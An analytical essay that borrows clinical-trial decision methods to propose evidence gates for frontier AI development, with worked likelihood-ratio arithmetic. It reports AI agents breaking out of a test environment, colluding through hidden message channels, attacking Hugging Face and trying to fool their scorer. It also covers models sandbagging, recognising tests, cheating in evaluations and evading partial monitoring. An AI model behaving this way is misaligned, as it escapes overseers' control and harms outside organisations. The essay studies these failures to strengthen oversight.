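The limits for a go/no-go decision should depend on how serious each mistake would be. *A flexible multi-metric Bayesian framework for decision-making* describes a rule whose designers set in advance the highest acceptable risk of dropping a clearly effective treatment. Teams can also base the limits on the money at stake. In a project described in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, the team first planned to require 8 responses from 40 patients. The modellers then simulated the project's expected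 financial value under different cut-offs, and the results suggested that the planned one was too cautious.

### Power and assurance

When planning a large trial, a company usually calculates the trial's power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if the drug is as effective as the company assumes. Companies typically enroll enough patients for 80% or 90% power. A trial with 90% power can have less than a 90% chance of success, because the drug may be less effective than assumed.

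In 2005, Anthony O'Hagan, John Stevens and Michael Campbell proposed calculating assurance, the probability of success averaged over everything the effect might be. If θ is the true effect and *f*(θ) describes how plausible the company considers each value, then

assurance = ∫ P(success | θ) *f*(θ) dθ

The table shows an example in which the company has planned its trial for 90% power at the effect it hopes for. Success means a statistically significant result in the drug's favour.

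| True effect | Probability beforehand | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As hoped | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Half as large | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| None | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The assurance is the sum of the last column, about 57%. Doubling the number of patients would raise the power from 90% to 99.6% but the assurance only to 69%. Even a very large trial could not raise the assurance much above 80%, because there is a 20% chance that the drug does nothing. Beyond a certain trial size, the company would do better to learn more about the drug beforehand than to add more patients.

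Assurance depends on the company's opinion of the drug, so an optimistic company will calculate a high figure. The definition of assurance also varies. *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* distinguishes a version that counts any significant result as a success, even one showing that the drug is harmful, from a version that requires the result to favour the new treatment.

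### Interim results and monitoring boards

A phase III trial can last for years, and it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo once the drug has clearly worked. But checking the results repeatedly gives researchers more chances to be misled. They conventionally call a result significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. If they check five times during the trial and stop at the first significant result, a drug with no effect has a 14% chance of appearing to work.

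Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false success, so interim boundaries require stronger evidence at each check than a single analysis would. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same p-value threshold throughout, about 1.6% for five checks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. With five checks, its thresholds are about 0.0005% at the first, 0.8% at the third and 4% at the last. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false success at 5%. Many researchers prefer the O'Brien-Fleming method because a trial then rarely ends on early results, which are often exaggerated, and the final threshold is close to the usual 5%.

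Investigators can also stop a trial that is unlikely to succeed. *Adaptive Biomarker-Based Design* bases this decision on the probability, given the results so far, that the trial will meet its success criterion. In the trial of 20 patients described above, the company needs 6 responses for a "go". If only 1 of the first 10 patients responds, the chance of at least 5 responses among the next 10 is about 5%, and the company could reasonably stop.

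Someone other than the people running the trial should review the interim results, because investigators who knew that the drug seemed to be working might recruit different patients or judge symptoms differently. Large trials therefore often have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians who see the results for each treatment while the investigators do not. The committee usually recommends whether to continue, and the company or a steering committee decides.

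*Treatment of pustular psoriasis with anakinra* is the plan for a two-stage trial. The trial could move to the second stage only if treated patients did better than the placebo group on at least one of two measures of the disease. The monitoring committee would then check that the drug was safe enough and make a recommendation to the steering committee and the funder. The test of benefit was easy to pass, since a useless drug would do better on a given measure half the time by chance, and on at least one of two more often. The committee's safety check was therefore the main protection before the second stage. The committee's review of the results was also not fully independent, because the funder was to contribute to it.

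### AstraZeneca's framework

BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) recounts that from 2005 to 2010 AstraZeneca took more drugs than average into late-stage trials, but they failed more often. The company reviewed its failures and revised its strategy in 2011. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the resulting framework for judging whether a project has the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Managers were supposed to reward staff for finding the truth about a drug rather than for advancing it.

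The share of AstraZeneca's drugs that got from selection for human testing to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from better go/no-go decisions. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 article on why drugs fail, notes that the company changed many things at once, including how it chose targets and patients and how it tested safety. A company that reforms after unusually bad years would also expect some improvement by chance.

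BioCentury also objected that the figures cover well-understood targets and conventional types of drug. A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier projects, and unfamiliar biology would be a harder test. Schuhmacher and colleagues put AstraZeneca's success rate from phase I to approval at 13.2% for 2006 to 2022, slightly below the average of the 18 companies. This does not contradict the improvement, because the period includes some of the bad years and the rate covers every phase through to approval. But it does make it harder to argue that the framework gave AstraZeneca a lasting advantage over its rivals.

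### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated their immune systems so strongly that all six became dangerously ill, and some suffered permanent injury.

The antibody acted much more powerfully in humans than in monkeys, partly because their immune cells differ. The starting dose had seemed cautious because monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large per kilogram of body weight. *TGN1412*, a review of the trial, concludes that basing the dose on a fraction of what was harmless in animals "proved dangerously wrong". Low-level immune reactions in the monkeys should also have prompted more caution, and the researchers had done too few tests on human cells.

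Staff in the TGN1412 trial dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the antibody before anyone recognised the danger. Waiting even one day between volunteers would probably have limited the injuries to one man. In the 3+3 design, investigators typically wait at least seven days between patients at the start of a trial.

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff. *Living in LALA land?*, a history of antibody design, credits the group's recommendations with considerable influence on later first-in-human trials. For risky drugs, the group advised companies to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people and to start there if it is lower than the dose suggested by animal toxicity. The two doses can differ greatly, as with TGN1412, whose starting dose was enough to occupy about 90% of its targets in the body. The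 group also recommended giving the drug to one person first and waiting before treating others. European regulators included similar advice in a 2007 guideline.

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on first-in-human trials in 2017, after a trial in Rennes, France, the year before in which one man died and other volunteers suffered brain injuries. They had taken repeated doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. Earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious harm, but this had not shown that the next dose level would be safe.

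### What carries over to AI

Developers of frontier models could adopt several of these practices, and some proposals for AI include similar gates. Developers could set their decision zones in advance and show interim results first to a committee whose members gain nothing from a release. They could also begin with one restricted use and wait before adding more, so that staff have time to notice the first failure.

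The changes after TGN1412 may be the most useful precedent. Much of a developer's evidence about a new model comes from weaker ones, just as TeGenero's came from monkeys. If the new model differs in some way that matters, a large margin below the level thought to be dangerous may still be too small. It is more cautious to start with the least access that lets the model do anything informative, and to expect that trouble could appear suddenly at the next step, as it did in Rennes.

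The statistics from drug trials are harder to transfer to AI because they assume that patients react more or less independently. If a drug severely harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Copies of an AI model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. A developer can test 3,000 copies and see no failures because the flaw appears only in a situation that the test did not include. When that situation arises in use, a large share of the copies may fail together.

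A clinical trial also limits the harm. The worst outcome of the TGN1412 trial would have been six deaths, and nobody outside the hospital was in danger. Exposing a few people first works because a drug can hurt roughly as many people as take it. A model under test can affect people who have nothing to do with the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so treating one user as equivalent to one patient would badly underestimate the risk.

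The timescales also differ. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from the first human trial to approval at 8–10 years, during which the active ingredient stays the same, whereas AI developers retrain and replace their models within months. Evidence from an early gate may describe a model that has been replaced by the time of the next gate decision, and a trial programme lasting years would end with approval for an obsolete model.

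Finally, a drug has the same effect whether or not anyone is testing it, so larger and longer trials give a steadily better picture of that effect. Patients and doctors can behave differently during a trial, and investigators deal with this by hiding who receives the placebo. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends, in which case repeating the test on more copies would produce more good results without showing how the model behaves afterwards.

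## How far tests and incidents can show that a model is controllable

A test result is informative only if controllable and uncontrollable models would tend to produce different results. The likelihood ratio measures how different. It is the number of times more probable a result is if the model is controllable than if it is not:

LR = P(result | controllable) / P(result | uncontrollable)

To update on a result, the developer divides the odds that the model is uncontrollable, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the likelihood ratio.

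In the running example, *p* starts at 5%, so the odds are 1 to 19. At the break-even probability of 1%, they are 1 to 99. The developer therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 99/19, or about 5.2, before it should continue.

The better of the two tests described earlier flags 90% of uncontrollable models and 10% of controllable ones. A controllable model is therefore 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely to pass as an uncontrollable one, and this ratio is high enough. The weaker test flags only 80% of uncontrollable models, so its ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, just short of enough. A flag on the better test has a ratio of one ninth, which raises the odds that the model is uncontrollable ninefold.

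### Combining tests

Likelihood ratios multiply when the tests' errors are independent. Two independent passes on 90% tests give a combined ratio of 9 × 9 = 81 and bring *p* down to 0.065%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the ratio stays at 9.

One obvious reason results may be correlated is that models can recognise tests. Suppose a share *s* of uncontrollable models recognise the 90% test and behave well until it is over, while the test catches 90% of the others as before. The share of uncontrollable models that pass is then *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). When *s* is 8%, about 17% of them pass and the ratio falls to 5.2. If *s* is any higher, a pass no longer justifies continuing.

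| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | *p* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the 80% test | 4.5 | 1.16% |
| Pass on the 90% test | 9 | 0.58% |
| Two independent passes on 90% tests | 81 | 0.065% |
| Two fully correlated passes | 9 | 0.58% |
| One pass on the 90% test, *s* = 8% | 5.2 | 1.0% |
| One pass on the 90% test, *s* = 20% | 3.2 | 1.6% |

More tests help only up to a point. If the same models recognise every test, they pass however many the developer runs, so the combined ratio can never exceed 1/*s*. If *s* is 5%, the ratio cannot exceed 20 and *p* cannot fall below about 0.26%. If *s* is above 19%, the ratio stays below 5.2, and no number of such tests would justify continuing.

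Nobody knows the value of *s*. Measuring it directly would require frontier models already known to be uncontrollable, so researchers have to estimate it from how often ordinary models recognise tests and from models they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

### Running a model many times without a failure

A developer can also run a model repeatedly and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability *r*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* runs with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 3,000 runs with no failures give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000.

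Serious failures can be much rarer than that. After the break-out at OpenAI, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking test runs for similar behaviour and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). At that rate, about 1 in 23,500, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The failures were also not independent. Four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. All six happened because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, so even a million runs in a properly sealed environment might have shown no such failures.

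Engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. Software that keeps an airliner in the air should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level. They also considered running several separately written programs in parallel, so that the system could keep working if one failed, but objected that testing could not confirm that the programs failed independently. A developer that multiplies the likelihood ratios of several AI tests also assumes independence without confirming it.

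Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if testers have no prior opinion about a system's failure rate and see it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For that chance to reach 99%, the system would first have to run for 99,000 hours without failing.

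Self-driving cars have a less demanding target, but it is still hard to reach. *Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, 2016) calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

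The developer in the running example has an easier task, because it only needs a ratio of 5.2. If an uncontrollable model would visibly misbehave in a share *r* of runs and a controllable one never would, *n* clean runs give a ratio of about e^(*rn*). This reaches 5.2 when *rn* is 1.65, so the developer needs 1,650 clean runs if *r* is 1 in 1,000 and 1.65 million if it is 1 in a million. The task is easier only because the developer was already 95% sure that the model was controllable, so most of its final confidence comes from that opinion rather than from testing.

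If an uncontrollable model never misbehaves during a test, *r* is zero and the ratio stays at 1, so clean tests give no evidence that a model is controllable, however many are run.

### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, choosing the questions that brought out that model's best performance. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%.

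These scores show what models can do when asked directly, but a model working on a task may never assess whether it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked for signs of this recognition in a model's internal processing. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems on a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. The suspicion appeared less often in models' written output, including roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment test.

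None of these percentages estimates *s*, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

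Both results could be right. Most current models may have few aims they would need to conceal, in which case recognising a test would barely change their average behaviour. But *s* concerns only uncontrollable models, and a model pursuing its own aims would have a strong reason to behave well while its developers were watching. A small average effect in ordinary models is therefore weak evidence that *s* is small.

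An average score can also hide a difference between how a model behaves in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare a model that behaves well in every test and never in real use with one that behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% when averaged over equal numbers of tests and real tasks. In another of their examples, a developer sets a limit of 10% on how often a model may scheme in real tasks, and tests find a rate of 5%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often outside tests, its rate in real tasks is 25%. Running more tests would measure the 5% rate more precisely but would not reduce the 20-point error.

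Some evaluators already discount their results because models may recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". However, METR thought that test recognition might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

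METR reasonably counted weeks of public use without a known incident as evidence, because evidence from real use does not depend on a model mistaking a test for reality. But in August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January, two months before METR's review. This happened before release and with the usual safeguards switched off, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, though it does show that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months.

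### Deliberate underperformance

A developer can show that a model is too weak to escape control only if the model performs as well as it can in tests. A model may instead underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which they had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

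The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it, and the testers identified the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The testers still got only two of the five right.

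These numbers are far too small to give a likelihood ratio. The exercise was harder than many real cases because people had designed the models to fool the testers, but easier in another respect because a model that underperforms without being designed to might resist the training. The more useful result for a developer is that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. A developer can train every model on examples of a task before measuring its performance, whether or not the developer suspects sandbagging. This works only for tasks on which someone can supply a correct example, and it measures a model's abilities without showing how the model will use them.

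### Evidence from earlier models

Developers know most about the models they have already used, and would like that evidence to count for the next one. Suppose a developer's current model has passed the 90% test, which leaves a 0.58% chance that it is uncontrollable. Let *t* be the probability that the finding carries over to the successor. If it does not, the developer is back at 5%. For the successor, then,

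*p* = *t* × 0.58% + (1 − *t*) × 5%

This is below 1% only if *t* is above about 90%. Even a developer certain about the old model would need *t* to be above 80%. Evidence about the old model is therefore enough by itself only when the two models are very similar.

The record since 2025 gives little support for such high confidence. Li and colleagues compared model families from three companies and found that the newest model in each family was the best at recognising tests. Google's older model scored 76% and its newer one 87%. Passing the same test may therefore be weaker evidence of controllability for each new generation.

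AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on hacking exercises with rules limiting how a model could reach its goal. Every model tried to break the rules in some of its runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, each from 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and concluded that the way a company trains its models matters a great deal. Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

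If controllable and uncontrollable models both cheat in about a tenth of their runs, catching a model cheating has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely helps distinguish the two kinds. Cheating that common may still be a reason to worry about all the models.

A few incidents can suggest a trend that later tests don't support. Anthropic's July review covered three incidents involving three different models. The newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When researchers later reran that model from earlier points in the same attack, it usually kept going, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

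Anthropic also built a simulation of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In one replicated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often they would do the same after mistaking a real system for a simulation, which is roughly what Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

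The original audits had given no warning. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one. Such a test is useful, but developers can write it only after they have thought of the situation or, as here, a model has run into it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure so far is the July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's test environment. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

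On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. That evening, one of them found that it could leave messages for the others in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

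The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the exercises. OpenAI had no check for improperly obtained answers, but the agents believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject such answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some agents took on experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

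The agents hoped to learn more about the scoring from data on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private information from the platform's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of those active on the message board at the time. They joined because they thought it would help the group, although their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

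The attack faded largely by accident. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an unrelated process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to OpenAI, its staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and then began containing it.

This was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost once it knew what was happening. But OpenAI found out six days after the attack had ended, too late to stop it. The agents were clearly misaligned, and no one effectively supervised them for more than a week. A model with the same tendencies but more ability to hide or persist could have caused a loss of control under that definition.

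OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Its own evidence partly supports this. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

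The rest of the evidence makes it hard to accept the July behaviour as an "outlier". Broken tasks, long runs and many agents working in parallel are ordinary in frontier development. OpenAI's agents had left one another messages as early as May, while working on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for tampering with their surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on. The models had an unusual opportunity to behave this way in July, but they had learned much of the behaviour beforehand.

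There had also been warnings, each of which would have been a reasonable trigger for a pause. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents running ExploitGym, and staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the software store. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the exercises on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

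In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse or how training had produced the behaviour. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

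### What one company's incident means for the others

Amodei advises other companies to treat the incident as their own. How far a company should follow this advice depends on how much more likely the incident was if that company's next model is uncontrollable than if it is controllable. That depends on how much of the behaviour came from training methods the companies share.

The evidence suggests that part of the behaviour has a shared cause. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules in AISI's exercises. Anthropic at first called its own incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and in reruns it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment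 and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by AISI on 4 August, in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, pursued a narrow task at the expense of people outside it.

The collective side of the incident is less likely to occur at other companies. In each of Anthropic's cases, one agent worked alone through a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and none tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents found new security flaws, organised themselves in hundreds and researched ways to falsify their records. OpenAI attributes the improvised collaboration partly to training its models to work with other agents. A company that does not train its models this way has less reason to expect such collaboration, although more companies may adopt this training as teams of agents become common.

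Other companies' silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened to them. The broadcaster KQED made this point when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures and no law in force required disclosure. Meta has since reported one too, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. If a company that had suffered such an incident had a 20% chance of finding and disclosing it, silence would be only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely from a company with no incident as from a company with one.

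New reports are also not always independent evidence. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. A company that multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each incident would count one misconfigured setup several times.

No one can calculate the right ratio for OpenAI's incident, but suppose another developer judges that the incident was twice as probable if its own next model is uncontrollable as if it is controllable. If that developer had put *p* at 0.5%, it would now be at almost exactly 1%, where it no longer has a clear reason to continue. If it had started at 5%, it would already have been pausing and would now be at 9.5%. It would then need a ratio of 10.4 to resume, and a pass on the 90% test gives only 9. Two independent passes would still be enough, as long as the model had not recognised both tests.

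## Gates for frontier scaling and the evidence each would need

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it wants to do with the model next. Good behavior in a sealed test may be enough to let ten engineers try the model, but not to let thousands of copies write the software that trains its successor. As in drug development, the developer can put a separate gate before each stage: starting a larger training run, using the new model inside the company, using it to develop its successor, releasing it, and planning the next increase in scale.

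The first four gates follow the steps that Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation treats separately. The planning gate was constructed for illustration, as were the cut-offs and fallbacks in the table below. No developer or government has adopted the whole sequence.

### The five gates

Before a training run, the developer can't test the model because it doesn't exist yet. It has to judge whether it could contain and test the most capable model the run might plausibly produce. The evidence for that judgment is the developer's security, its past forecasts and its previous model. If the developer is wrong, a thief can take the weights, or the model can cause harm before anyone has decided to use it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July.

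Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model on such grounds. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not start until at least January, and that Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, not a response to an incident. The delay is at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's main reason, which was to improve the security "guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Those are sensible things to fix first, but a full gate would also state what the new security has to achieve before training starts, because reaching January does not show that the work has succeeded.

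Once the model exists, the company must decide whether its own staff may use it. Allowing this requires being able to notice when the model exceeds its permissions and stop it before it does serious harm, such as copying its own weights to outside computers. At this stage, OpenAI had to withdraw a model that could work towards one objective for a long time. When a computer it had been using disappeared, the model logged in to others belonging to the same user and tried to get into those of other employees. On another occasion it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out.

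OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no further serious circumvention of the safeguards. The episode is a good argument for starting with limited, monitored use, because no test reproduces real work exactly. A few weeks without serious circumvention are weaker evidence that the changes will prevent rarer failures.

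If a model that helps develop its successor plants a flaw in the training data or quietly does poor safety research, switching it off doesn't undo the damage. At the gate for this use, the developer asks whether people can check the model's work as fast as the model produces it. A gate at release would come too late, and might never apply because the developer may not release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's best model this summer, known only as Model 2, was for internal use only.

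Release exposes a model to people who will try to misuse it and to situations that nobody tested. The company has to judge whether its safeguards will hold and whether it could withdraw access if they didn't. It can reach different conclusions for different groups of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to anyone and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

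Finally, before ordering chips for the next increase in scale, the company should ask whether its current tests and safeguards would still work on the stronger model. If it gets this wrong, it may find out only when it is about to start training, when it has already spent the money and has a strong reason to go ahead.

| Gate | Go | Stop | Test further | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | Past forecasts held up, staff can explain the last model's incidents, and the weights are secure | A mock thief gets the weights, or a serious incident has no explanation | The forecast range includes abilities the developer could not contain | Stay at the present scale |
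| Internal use | The model passes its alignment audit, monitors cover every agent with sensitive permissions, and a stop drill succeeds | The model evades monitoring or resists a shutdown | It breaks minor rules, or may have recognised the audit | A few staff use it without internet access |
| Developing a successor | Outside reviewers agree, and staff can trace and remove the model's work | The model sabotages research, or speeds it up beyond a fixed limit | Reviewers disagree, or the tests no longer register progress | An older model assists research |
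| Release | Safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and the company can withdraw access | Attackers reliably defeat the safeguards | Attackers succeed occasionally, or internal use was brief | Vetted users only |
| Next increase in scale | Tests still catch deliberately misaligned models | Results repeatedly exceed the forecast range | Results miss the forecast once, for unclear reasons | Plan a smaller increase |

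The developer goes ahead only if it meets every condition for "go", and a single "stop" result halts the activity. The fallback applies by default at the review date. This rule would delay some models that are ready. If a ready model has a 95% chance of meeting each of seven independent conditions, about 30% of such models would fail at least one. The alternative is to let strong results offset weak ones, but a good alignment audit does not protect the weights from theft.

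### What developers now supply

Most of the public evidence comes from risk reports, in which a developer describes its models' behavior, its protections and how much danger it thinks remains. Anthropic's first was a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Unlike a safety case, a risk report can conclude that the risk is at any level, so it does not settle a decision unless someone has set an acceptable level beforehand.

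**Alignment audits.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight claims. Much depends on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight without leaving signs. If that is true, an audit that finds no signs of severe misalignment is informative. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, that models might recognise tests more often, and that either might change suddenly with scale.

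Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, in which a model with such capabilities might hide them. The list of dangers is another weak point. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, from half-hearted safety research to a model copying its own weights to outside computers. Ruling these out gives limited assurance about pathways nobody has thought of. The July break-out fits the list poorly, because much of the damage was incidental to agents trying to pass a test. A stricter audit would include models secretly trained to misbehave, and a pass would count only if the auditors caught them.

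**The incident record.** A company's record of incidents is only as good as its search for them. Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August while staff were preparing transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found nothing else as serious. The effort was impressive, but it depended on the company's own model and looked for a kind of failure the company already knew about.

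In a narrower test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately provided internet access and the usual safeguards were off, so this is not the rate in ordinary use, but the actions also can't be blamed on a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better-sealed test environments fix only the security, so before the next training run the company would also need evidence about the two alignment problems.

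**Monitoring coverage.** In August, roughly half of the text that Anthropic's internal agents handled passed through an automated monitor at some point, and about 50 records a week went to a person for review. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover every agent and that there were simple ways to disable it. It argues that a misaligned model would usually try more than once, that some of those attempts would be monitored, and that staff would catch at least one.

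Suppose monitors cover a share *c* of activity and catch a share *d* of the harmful acts they cover. The chance of catching at least one of *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *cd*)^*k*

With *c* at 50% and *d* at 80%, staff would catch a single attempt 40% of the time, and at least one of five attempts 92% of the time. This works well against slow, repeated sabotage, but it fails against a model that acts only in the unmonitored half, and it helps little if the first attempt does irreversible damage. The internal-use gate should therefore require coverage of every agent that could do serious harm, rather than rely on an average.

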